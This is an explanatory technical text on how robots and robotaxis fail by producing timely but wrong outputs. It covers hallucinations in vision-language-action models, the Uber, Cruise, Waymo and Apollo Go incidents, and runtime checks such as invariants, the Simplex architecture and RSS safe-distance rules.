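Some newer robots replace all or part of the map and the planner with a neural network that takes camera pictures and written instructions. A vision-language model answers in text, such as a list of rooms to go through. A vision-language-action model (VLA) produces movements, such as how far to move a robot arm and when to close its gripper. Both process their input in much the same way:

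1. The software divides the picture into small patches and the instruction into pieces of words, and turns each patch and piece into a list of numbers.
2. The network combines these lists, using patterns that it learned from large collections of pictures, text and, for a VLA, recorded robot movements.
3. A vision-language model produces its answer one piece of text at a time. Some VLAs, such as OpenVLA, produce movements piece by piece in the same way. Others, such as π0.5, start from random numbers and refine them into a smooth movement.
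4. The robot carries out the movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the process starts again.

None of these steps requires the network to record that a particular cell is free. It learns to produce outputs that resemble its training examples, and a confident but false answer can resemble them closely. Timing doesn't help detect such an answer, because a VLA's running time, like an image-recognition network's, is usually nearly constant. A text answer takes longer if it has more words, but "the corridor is clear" is shorter than a description of the obstacle and the way around it, so the false answer may well arrive sooner than the correct one.

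Researchers call such outputs hallucinations. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) defines an action hallucination as an action that is physically impossible in the robot's current situation. It also gives a mathematical reason to expect some from models that start with random numbers.

In the example, a robot has to get past a kitchen island to reach a microwave, and its training data contain paths on both the left and the right. For a given picture, the model produces the left-hand path from some random numbers and the right-hand path from others. If the path varies continuously with these numbers, gradually changing them from a "left" value to a "right" value must move the path across the island, so some values in between produce a path through it. The probability of such a path is therefore above zero, though it may be very small. This argument doesn't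 apply if the model can jump from one path to the other.

### Routes that do not exist

*CapNav* (Su, Liu et al., 2026) tested how well 13 vision-language models plan routes through buildings, using 45 scans of real interiors but no physical robot. Each model received a video tour, a list of named places and a description of a person or robot, including its size and whether it could climb stairs. The model had to decide whether that person or robot could get from one place to another, and by what route. Annotators determined the correct answers by steering a 3D shape the size of the person or robot through each scan.

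Su and colleagues found a hallucinated path in 659 (44 per cent) of 1,500 sampled answers and an invented obstacle in 418 (28 per cent). These percentages describe only the sample and are not an error rate for all the answers. The cart's owners would notice an invented obstacle because the cart would not move, but they might not notice an imaginary path until the cart tried to follow it.

All 13 models also failed to recognise when a passage was too narrow. Unlike the glass door, which leaves no sign in the sensor data, the narrow passages were visible in the video, so better models could in principle judge them correctly. Su and colleagues ran the tests in November 2025 with models such as Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 Pro, which now have successors. The task is also hard for people, with four volunteers averaging 0.61 on the study's overall score, where 1 is perfect and random wandering scores 0.29.

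Simulated navigation tests can hide such errors. Pham (2026) points out in *Successful but Unsafe* that in many of these tests, a robot that hits an obstacle slides along it and continues. It can therefore plan a path through a table, scrape around the edge and still get credit for reaching its goal.

*MemVLN* (2026) reports real-world tests in which a G1 humanoid robot followed written directions. With the full system, the robot reached its goal in 12 of 30 runs and touched something in 14. Some of these contacts may have come from late commands rather than an imaginary free path, because the robot sent its pictures over Wi-Fi to another computer and waited for a command. A timing monitor might have caught some of the late commands, but the collision rate alone isn't enough to tell how many.

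### Objects that are not there

Researchers can test robot arms for hallucinations directly by removing or moving an object. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) does this in simulation. In one test, a model had learned to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When the researchers took the bottle away, the arm still moved to where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on air.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) compared six VLAs on the same family of simulated tasks. The researchers swapped the requested object with another and left the instruction unchanged. Five of the six models then closed the gripper almost exclusively at the requested object's old position, where the other object now stood. In some of these models, the instruction had little effect on where the arm went. In others, including π0.5, changing the instruction redirected the arm, but to where the newly named object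 had been during training.

This resembles the outdated map, except that the network's learned connections store the old positions. A new laser scan can overwrite an old cell in an occupancy grid, but here the arm went to the object's old position even though the new picture clearly showed the object in its new place.

*InstructMove* (2026) reports how π0.5 responded to instructions that named a missing object in 100 fixed benchmark scenes. The model reached for some object in 99 per cent of scenes and lifted one in 66 per cent. When the instruction said only "object", the figures were 100 and 66 per cent, so naming a missing object made almost no difference to whether the arm acted. The model may simply have picked up whatever was in view, without hallucinating the missing object. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) found that all six models it tested started moving even when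 the instruction was blank.

An arm can also carry on after it has failed to pick something up. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, call this state hallucination, in which a robot acts as if it had reached a state that it hasn't. They distinguish closing the gripper in empty space, carrying nothing to the destination, and opening the empty gripper there. The results for the original models in simulation were:

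| | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated tasks | Picking and placing on a table, with changes in lighting and background | Picking and placing in kitchens |
| Runs with at least one state hallucination | 70% | 40% |
| Runs in which the arm carried nothing to the destination | 38% | 8% |
| Runs that included a hallucination and failed | 60% | 37% |
| Runs that succeeded | 26% | 42% |

Lee and colleagues don't state the number of simulated runs. The two columns also come from different tasks, so they don't show that π0.5 is the more reliable model. In 10 per cent of OpenVLA's runs, the arm hallucinated but still completed the task, for example by trying again after grasping at air.

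The researchers then retrained the models to suppress patterns of internal activity that accompanied the hallucinations. This lowered the share of simulated runs with a hallucination to 44 per cent for OpenVLA and 23 per cent for π0.5. In 50 runs with a real robot arm, retraining reduced failures involving hallucinations by an average of 22 percentage points, so the unmodified models must have failed this way in at least 22 per cent of the real runs on average.

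When a robot arm moves across a table with an empty gripper, its software still sends commands at the usual rate and runs each stage in the correct order. If the builders had placed AUTOSAR-style checkpoints at "grasp", "carry" and "release", the software would pass all three even though the arm carried nothing.

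## Robotaxis that responded on time and did the wrong thing

A robotaxi runs the same loop as the warehouse cart, but it shares the road with people and other vehicles, so its software also has to predict where they will be a few seconds later. Investigators and companies have published accounts of several robotaxi accidents and traffic violations. In most of these incidents, the car detected something, responded promptly and did the wrong thing.

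### Perception, prediction and decision

A perception error is a mistake about what is around the machine now, such as missing a pedestrian. A prediction error is a mistake about what nearby people and objects will do next. A decision error is a bad choice of action despite adequate perception and prediction.

Suppose a worker is walking along a side aisle towards the cart's corridor. If the scanner misses her, that is a perception error. If the software detects her but predicts that she will stop at the corner, and she doesn't, that is a prediction error. If it correctly predicts that she will step out, but the planner still commands 2 m/s because the builders gave too much weight to punctuality, that is a decision error.

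To diagnose a real accident, it helps to imagine correcting the machine's world model one part at a time. If the machine would have behaved well had it known which objects were present and where they were, the problem was perception. If it also needed to know how they were about to move, the problem was prediction. If it would have done the same thing even with all this information, the problem was the decision. Many accidents involve more than one of these errors.

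All three are content failures, which can occur without changing the timing of any output. They differ in which checks can catch them. Comparing the planned path with the world model can catch a decision error, but not an error in the world model, as in the glass door case.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and software. It was driving itself at about 44 mph (20 m/s), with an operator in the driver's seat who was supposed to take over in an emergency.

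The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB found that the radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the lidar, a laser scanner on the roof, detected her 0.4 seconds later. The software then had to classify her as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", meaning an unknown object.

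The class mattered because the software used it to predict her path. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the software combined the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history, with the assumption that it would normally follow the lane. It treated an unknown object as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its tracking history.

Suppose a person is 3 m from the car's lane and walking towards it at 1.4 m/s. From two positions measured 0.1 s apart, which differ by 14 cm, the software can calculate her speed and predict that she will reach the lane in about 2.1 s. If it discards the earlier position, it can't calculate her speed, and if it then assumes she is standing still, it predicts that she will stay 3 m from the lane. The next measurement would correct this, unless the software reclassified her again first.

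In Tempe, the class kept changing:

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path | Braking needed to stop in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None | 1.8 m/s² |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | 2.0 m/s² |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | 2.5 m/s² |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | 2.7 m/s² |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Stationary and along the next lane, alternately | 2.7 to 3.9 m/s² |
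| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | 4.0 m/s² |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | 4.2 m/s² |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | 6.8 m/s² |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 8.4 m/s² |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 46 m/s² |

The last column gives the constant deceleration needed to stop the car just short of the woman, estimated from the recorded speeds and ignoring any delay in the brakes. Uber's software could brake at up to 7 m/s², so the car could have started braking more than four seconds after the first detection and still stopped in time.

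The car did not brake for her because none of her predicted paths led into its lane. At 1.5 seconds, when the software placed her partly in the lane, it planned to steer around her on the right, the direction she was walking.

The sensors detected an object from 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified it as a pedestrian. The NTSB explains that the design did not allow for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk. The software also wrongly predicted that she was either standing still or moving along the road, until she was directly in front of the car.

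### One second without braking

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software predicted a collision that it could not prevent within its braking limit. Uber had designed it to respond to such emergencies with "action suppression", which held back the brakes for one second, or until the operator took over, while the software verified the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had introduced the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The system did not warn the operator when the delay began.

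If the hazard remained after that second, the software was designed to brake hard only if this would prevent the collision, not merely make it less severe. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed down gradually. In Tempe, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (17.4 m/s).

If the car had braked at a constant 7 m/s² from the start of that second, it would have hit her at about 18 mph, with roughly a fifth of the energy. The real reduction would have been smaller, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. At the permitted rate of 5 m/s³, the car needed 1.4 s to reach 7 m/s² but had only 1.2 s before impact.

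By this stage the software had the right position and predicted a collision, so holding back the brakes was a decision error. The suppression lasted exactly as long as Uber had specified, so the software kept to its specified timing even though the car braked too late. A deadline monitor would have raised an alarm only if its timing contract had required braking within, say, 200 ms of detecting an emergency, and Uber's design required the software to hold back the brakes instead.

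The car recorded no sensor or system failures during the trip. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says the system was designed to alert the operator and hand back control after sensor errors or faults such as data-recording problems. A similar alert had sounded about 19 minutes before the crash to signal that the system was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. The absence of recorded failures suggests that a timing monitor would have had nothing to report before the crash, but the NTSB did not make that finding.

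### The other checks on the Uber car

The operator was the main safeguard, and she was looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which used a separate radar and camera to detect pedestrians. Uber's system deactivated it whenever the Uber software was driving. The two sets of radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for which commands took priority if both systems sent them.

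Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of how the woman might have walked. The system braked 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. In 17 simulations the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo was evaluating its own product and assumed that the sensors worked ideally, but the results suggest that a second system with its own sensors could have prevented the death.

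A simpler check might have compared the woman's successive positions. An object that the software repeatedly labels as stationary should not be several metres further across the road a few seconds later. A monitor could also have raised an alarm because the software changed its classification of a nearby object so often. Both checks would have needed access to the world model, but neither would have had to recognise a pedestrian.

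After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its class changed. It also removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision, and raised the jerk limit (how fast braking can increase) to 20 m/s³. Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of its software. According to the NTSB, the company reported that this version correctly classified the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. The new version included other improvements, so this result does not isolate the effect of keeping the tracking history.

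### Cruise's car in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her another 20 feet (6 m) while she was trapped underneath. She was severely injured.

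Cruise (2024) published the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation of Cruise's dealings with regulators, together with a partly redacted technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Cruise had hired Exponent, and the analysis relies on Cruise's data. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), one of the experts in the Toyota trial, combines the two reports' timelines and draws his own conclusions. He is much more critical of the car's design than Exponent is.

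The Cruise car's perception was good at first. The car had been tracking the woman for 35 seconds by the time the Nissan hit her, and its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But the planning software checked these paths only for conflicts with the Cruise car's own route. Exponent found that the software did not account for a collision between the Nissan and the woman, so it did not predict that she might end up in the car's lane.

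After the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise car tracked her only intermittently. She landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her, which Exponent calculated was also the last moment when a braking command could have prevented the impact. The car sent its command 0.25 seconds before impact, because it had detected something in the road ahead, and hit her at 18.6 mph (8.3 m/s).

Exponent wrote in its summary that the car might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the first collision. Koopman argues that it had enough time, and Exponent's figures support him. The Nissan hit the woman 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, which left the Cruise car 2.1 seconds to start braking. But a car that waited until she was in its lane would have had to react instantly. Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her.

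Koopman also criticises the car for accelerating earlier, while the woman was walking across its lane. It sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph during those 2.6 seconds because it correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time. But California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action to keep the pedestrian safe. Koopman considers the acceleration a potential violation, so the car may have made a decision error even though its prediction was correct.

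### A frontal impact recorded as a side impact

After the collision, the car had to determine where it had been hit, because its response depended on the location. Exponent gives the following sequence, with times measured from the impact:

1. At 0 s, the front bumper hit the woman, and the software registered a collision. To locate it, the software looked up the latest tracking data. The woman was so close to the car that the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software concluded that the impact was on the side.
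2. At 1.78 s, the car came to a stop. After a frontal impact, its programmed response would have been an emergency stop. After a side impact, it was to pull over to the edge of the road.
3. The car was already in the outermost lane, which met the requirement for pulling over. But the lane's edge was mislabelled on its map, so the software did not accept the position.
4. At 1.83 s, the car started moving again. It reached 7.7 mph (3.4 m/s) while dragging the woman.

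The car's world model was wrong about both the side impact and the position of the lane's edge. If it had been right about either, the car might have stayed where it was. Given these errors, pulling over was the correct decision under Cruise's rules.

The rules were also open to question. Cruise wanted its cars to move out of traffic after a minor collision, which makes sense if the car knows where everyone is. Here, the car had hit a pedestrian, and she had just disappeared from its tracking data while beside it. Exponent says that an attentive human driver would have realised that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

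A cautious rule could have required the car to wait after any collision until a person had looked at the scene. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from Cruise's remote assistance staff before it moved. The staff connected to its cameras within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. The car had waited only 0.05 seconds between stopping and moving again, so they had no time to intervene.

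A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. A check that kept the car still whenever an unidentified object was touching or under it could have used that detection.

### The fault signal that stopped the car

A fault signal ended the car's pull-over early. The traction control system responded to the resistance of the woman's body 3.8 seconds after the impact. According to Exponent, the left rear wheel had also turned by a different amount from the other three. The accumulated difference put the car into a "degraded state" at 5.8 seconds, Cruise's term for when the system has recorded one or more failures that limit how well it can drive. The car stopped at 8.8 seconds.

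This plausibility test was a very simple content check, because it compared measured values. When a car drives normally in a straight line, its wheels turn by nearly the same amount, so a large difference suggests a fault. The test was part of the car's malfunction monitoring, but Exponent found no failed hardware and no software fault that could have contributed to the accident. The woman's body had disturbed the wheels, which set off the alarm and stopped the car, but the world model still did not include her.

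Koopman says the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 m). Such a test is hard to rely on, though, because a person under a car will not always change how its wheels turn.

The reports also differ on how quickly the car reacted. Exponent says the degraded state caused an immediate stop. Koopman points out that Cruise itself describes the state as slowing the car gradually, and the timing supports him. The car took three seconds to stop after the alarm. Even if it was still moving at its top speed of 3.4 m/s when the alarm came, its average deceleration was only about 1.1 m/s². When it braked after the impact, it had averaged 0.44 g, or 4.3 m/s², which would have stopped it from 3.4 m/s in about 0.8 seconds.

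Exponent found no relevant hardware or software faults. This suggests that the programs ran on schedule and that a timing monitor had nothing to report, though the latter is again an inference. Koopman describes the car's problems as functional insufficiencies, the type of shortcoming that ISO 21448 covers.

### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo robotaxis stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early.

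Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 cars. The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including public and school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the intentions of other road users. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the road.

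The car must have detected the bus, since it was already yielding to it. The prediction was wrong if the software expected the bus to drive away while its stop arm was still out. The decision was also wrong, because a car should not pass a bus that is letting children cross, even when the car really is blocking a priority vehicle. Waymo's remedy addresses the decision error with new software that no longer prioritizes clearing the road over waiting for the bus.

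The feature for clearing the road existed before the August release but had not caused this behaviour. A change to the prediction software made an old decision rule dangerous. A check on the output could have enforced the rule that once the car has recognised a school bus with its stop arm out, it may not pass until the arm is back in.

Waymo found the problem by monitoring its fleet. The first known event was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then continued. In October, engineers investigated why cars were passing stopped school buses more often. The company installed the new software on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the error and no collisions. The first event did not lead to a citation, so the citations do not cover every event.

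### Slowing down for a flood

On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car without passengers came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says the car detected water that might be too deep to drive through, and "proceeded at reduced speed". The road was impassable. The filing does not describe what happened to the car in the water.

The world model included the hazard, so it was at least partly right, and the car responded by slowing down. A monitor that checked only whether the car reacted to a detected hazard within a set time might have recorded a success.

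Slowing down is a reasonable compromise for many hazards. If a car's software cannot classify an object ahead as a plastic bag or a rock, a lower speed allows more time to identify it and reduces the damage if the classification is wrong. Slowing down works less well for deep water, because a car that enters slowly can still lose control. The safe choice is to stop before the water and wait until there is good evidence that it is shallow.

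This suggests a decision error, but the filing isn't conclusive. It describes the water only as "potentially" untraversable, and gives neither the car's depth estimate nor its confidence in that estimate. If the software had classified the water as shallow, perception would have contributed too. Depth is hard to estimate from the surface of the water alone. A checker could have handled the uncertainty with a rule against driving into standing water of unknown depth.

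The recall covered 3,791 cars. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather restrictions and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads with a high risk of flooding. These measures avoid the situation without changing how the car makes decisions. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May. In its letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA required an amended report describing the final remedy.

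### Freeway construction zones

Another recall, in June 2026, covered 3,871 cars that could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), in its amended version of 2 July, describes two groups of events:

- In Phoenix, there was one event on 11 April and there were five on 19 April. The cars did not recognise signs that closed the ramps, and drove past them into construction zones that had been planned in advance.
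- In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars entered lanes with active construction on 18 May by driving between the cones that marked the closure.

The Phoenix events were perception errors, according to this description. For the Bay Area, Waymo says that the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. Giving too much priority to other hazards would be a decision error. For example, a car might recognise the closure but move between the cones to get away from a fast vehicle behind it, which it treated as the greater danger. Not recognising the closure would be a perception error. Waymo does not say in the filing how many of the seven cars made each error.

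Seven cars did this on one day, which suggests a common cause, because identical software tends to make identical mistakes, as the copies of the cart's planner did at the glass door. Comparing the cars' routes with an up-to-date list of planned closures could have prevented the Phoenix events. A rule against crossing a line of cones could have caught the others, provided the software recognised the cones.

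Waymo first restricted freeway driving. In its filing of 17 June, it promised only software improvements and new operating procedures. According to the July amendment, the new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that has entered a zone. It began installing the update on 16 June, resumed freeway driving from 25 June, and had updated all its driverless cars by 29 June.

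These changes address both perception and decision, matching the "and/or" in the description. Slowing down in a suspected construction zone also helps when perception remains uncertain. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) describes the defect as both entering a closed zone and continuing at speed, so a car that slows down should do less harm even if it still enters one by mistake.

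Waymo's three filings mention no crashed programs and no late or missing outputs. But the filings are short, Waymo left the cause field blank in each, and none contains second-by-second records like those for the Uber and Cruise cars. It is reasonable to infer that the software ran on time, but this has not been established.

### A construction pit in Chongqing

In August 2025, a robotaxi from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, fell into a construction pit in Chongqing. The fall alone does not show which kind of error caused it. The sensors may have missed the pit, as the cart's horizontal scanner would miss a flight of stairs. The car may have relied on a map made before the digging began. Or it may have detected a barrier and chosen a path around it, like the Waymo cars that drove between the cones.

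A timing failure could also have caused the fall, for example if the software detected the pit but sent the braking command a second late. To distinguish these explanations, investigators would need the car's sensor data, its world model and the times of its commands.

### The cases side by side

For the Uber, Cruise and Waymo cases, the last column of the table is an inference from what the reports say about faults.

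| Case | Main errors | What the car did | Check that could have objected | Alarm from a timing monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Perception (wrong class), prediction (stationary or along the road), decision (no braking for one second) | Hit a pedestrian at 39 mph, 5.6 s after first detecting her | Independent emergency braking, or a comparison of successive positions | Probably none |
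| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023: before the impact | Prediction (did not anticipate a pedestrian thrown into its lane) | Sent a braking command 0.25 s before impact | A rule to brake when a collision is likely in the next lane | Probably none |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023: after the impact | Perception (side impact, wrong lane edge), and arguably decision | Moved off 0.05 s after stopping and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet | A rule to wait for remote staff, or a check for objects under the car. A comparison of wheel rotation did stop the car, but late | Probably none |
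| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | Prediction (blocking a priority vehicle), decision (moving took priority) | Stopped or slowed, then passed the bus too early | A rule against passing while the stop arm is out | Probably none |
| Waymo, flooded road, 2026 | Decision, possibly also perception of depth | Slowed down and drove on | A rule against entering water of unknown depth | Probably none |
| Waymo, construction zones, 2026 | Perception in Phoenix, perception or decision in the Bay Area | Drove past closure signs or between cones | A list of planned closures, or a rule against crossing a line of cones | Probably none |
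| Apollo Go, Chongqing, 2025 | Unknown | Fell into a construction pit | Depends on the cause | Unknown |

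## Checking the output against safety rules

Many of the robotaxi failures would have broken a rule that is easy to state, such as not passing a school bus while its stop arm is out. To enforce such a rule, a monitor has to read the content of an output. The simplest such monitors compare one number with a limit, while more demanding ones test every planned path and can replace it with a safer command.

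### Range tests and invariants

A range test checks whether a value lies between two limits. For example, the cart's motor controller might reject any speed above 2 m/s. A consistency test compares values that should agree, such as the speed measured at the wheels and the speed calculated from successive laser scans. Both tests check invariants, which are conditions that must hold whenever the machine is running. An invariant can also depend on past events, as in "the cart stands still within two seconds of someone pressing the emergency stop".

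Even a range test is easy to get wrong. If a programmer writes "raise an alarm if the speed is greater than 2", a command of −5 m/s raises no alarm, because −5 is less than 2, and the cart reverses at 5 m/s. The value NaN ("not a number"), which computers store for results such as zero divided by zero, also raises no alarm, because "NaN is greater than 2" evaluates to false. A safer test accepts a command only if −2 ≤ speed ≤ 2, which rejects both values.

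Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems*, report that negative or NaN speeds broke the limits of several robots. They also found that ArduPilot, an open-source drone autopilot, exceeded its speed limit in normal operation even though its speed in each direction was within the limit. For example, a machine moving at 1.8 m/s both forwards and sideways has an actual speed of about 2.5 m/s, which exceeds a 2 m/s limit.

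The researchers replayed recorded runs of each robot's software while changing values in its messages, and looked for crashed programs and broken invariants (conditions that should always hold). Only the invariants revealed 22 of the 27 bugs found in an unmanned ground vehicle and 9 of the 34 found in four open-source systems. Some invariants concerned timing, such as how often a warehouse robot sent its messages, so these counts do not measure content failures alone. One bug made a robot's arm hit the robot's own body. The researchers reported it, but the developers did not fix it, and the robot later damaged the tool on its arm beyond repair.

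These were tests during development, but a machine can check the same conditions while it works. None of the tests described so far would reject the command at the glass door, because "2 m/s straight ahead" is within the cart's range. To reject it, a checker has to take the cart's surroundings into account.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

A checker that rejects a command also needs something to put in its place. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the Simplex architecture for this purpose. It has three parts:

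- The complex controller performs well but is too complicated to verify. It may contain neural networks.
- The simple controller does less, but engineers can verify that it keeps the machine safe. On the cart, it might only brake in a straight line.
- The decision module passes on the complex controller's commands as long as they are safe, and otherwise switches to the simple controller.

This design is attractive because engineers have to verify only the last two parts, which *Certified Control* (2021) calls a small trusted base. If those parts work, the cart's planner can be as complicated as its builders like, since a mistake in the planner can't get past the decision module.

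Aerospace engineers call the same idea run-time assurance, and ASTM F3269 is a standard practice for applying it to aircraft with complex functions. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the complex controller can be a human pilot. The backup controller calculates a safe command continuously, so one is always ready when the decision logic switches to it. Some designs adjust the complex controller's command gradually instead of switching.

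*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that this protection requires the simple controller and the decision module to execute correctly in every control cycle. If a fault in the operating system crashes them, the protection is lost. On the cart, a watchdog that the checker kicks after each check would apply the brakes in that case.

### Switching early enough

The decision module must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent the harm. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines this condition precisely using two sets of states. Admissible states satisfy all the safety constraints. Recoverable states are the admissible states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.

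The cart is in an admissible state whenever it is not touching anything. When it is moving at 2 m/s towards a wall half a metre away, its state is still admissible, but it needs 1 m to stop. If the decision module switched at that point, the cart would hit the wall at 1.4 m/s. The state is recoverable only if the distance d to the wall is at least v²/(2a), which is v²/4 with the cart's brakes.

Even switching at the edge of the recoverable set is too late if the checker runs only every 100 ms. Suppose it runs when the cart is 1.1 m from the wall. The cart could still stop in time, so the checker passes the command. By the next check the cart is 0.9 m away, and it hits the wall at about 0.6 m/s even with the brakes fully on.

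*A Distributed Simplex Architecture* describes a common remedy, which is to shrink the recoverable set by the most the state can change in one cycle. For the cart at 2 m/s, this is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 m. The rule becomes "switch if d < 0.1v + v²/4", so at that speed the cart must start braking at least 1.2 m from the wall.

The builders also need to know how well the simple controller performs. If the floor is sometimes dusty and the brakes then slow the cart at only 1 m/s², it needs 2.2 m to stop. A rule based on the dusty floor makes the cart brake a metre too early on a clean one. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes how switching conditions that engineers work out in advance take little computing time but become overcautious if the description of the recoverable region is too narrow.

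### A safe distance behind another car

On a road, the obstacle ahead is usually moving too. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, includes a formula for the smallest safe distance between two cars travelling in the same direction:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max).

Here v_r is the rear car's speed, v_f is the front car's speed, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at a rate of up to a before it responds, and then brakes at b_min or harder. The front car brakes no harder than b_max. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

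Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can.

1. During the response time, the rear car is still accelerating and covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 m. Its speed rises to 21 m/s.
2. It then brakes at 4 m/s² and needs another 21²/8 = 55.1 m.
3. Meanwhile, the front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 m.
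4. The safe distance is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m, or about two seconds of driving.

Most of this distance comes from assuming that the rear car brakes only half as hard as the front car. If the rear car could also be relied on to brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance would fall to 12.8 m.

The formula also applies to the cart. A wall has v_f = 0, and if the cart doesn't accelerate during a response time of 0.1 s, the safe distance is 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 m, the same as before.

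A car can apply the formula only to objects in its world model. If its software has missed the car ahead, it has no distance to compare with 40.4 m and detects no violation. Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) therefore treat perceived and overlooked hazards separately in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*. They describe the aim of RSS as ensuring that a correctly perceived hazard never leads to an accident, provided that all vehicles follow the rules, which leaves overlooked hazards outside that aim.

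In Popov and colleagues' model, the failure rate of perception can be higher than a manufacturer's target accident rate, because overlooking a car does no harm when that car is far away. But they conclude that perception must still be very reliable. They estimated from drone recordings of German motorways that hazards between vehicles last about four seconds on average. If the software misses the car ahead for that long, it may miss the whole hazard.

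### Sensors with different weaknesses

A checker that applies the 1.2 m rule to the planner's own world model will accept the path through the glass door until impact, because the model doesn't contain the glass. To reject the path, the checker needs data from a sensor that can detect the glass.

A second laser scanner would protect the cart if the first one broke, but its light would pass through the glass too. An ultrasonic sensor may do better, because glass reflects sound. Suppose, with invented figures, that the laser scanner misses 90 of every 100 closed glass doors and an ultrasonic sensor misses 5. A second scanner of the same type would miss nearly the same 90. With the ultrasonic sensor added, the cart would miss at most 5, because it would miss a door only when both sensors did.

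The new sensor must detect the door early enough for the cart to stop. At 2 m/s, it needs a reliable range of at least 1.2 m. If it detects glass only from 0.8 m, the builders must limit the cart's speed to 1.6 m/s, the solution to 0.1v + v²/4 = 0.8. Ultrasonic sensors can also miss obstacles, because smooth glass at an angle can reflect the sound away from the sensor and soft materials can absorb it.

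Separate sensors don't make a check independent if their data pass through shared software. On Schiaparelli, the software combined correct radar data with a wrong tilt estimate and calculated the wrong altitude. The cart's ultrasonic checker could make a similar error if it relied on the planner's estimate of the cart's heading.

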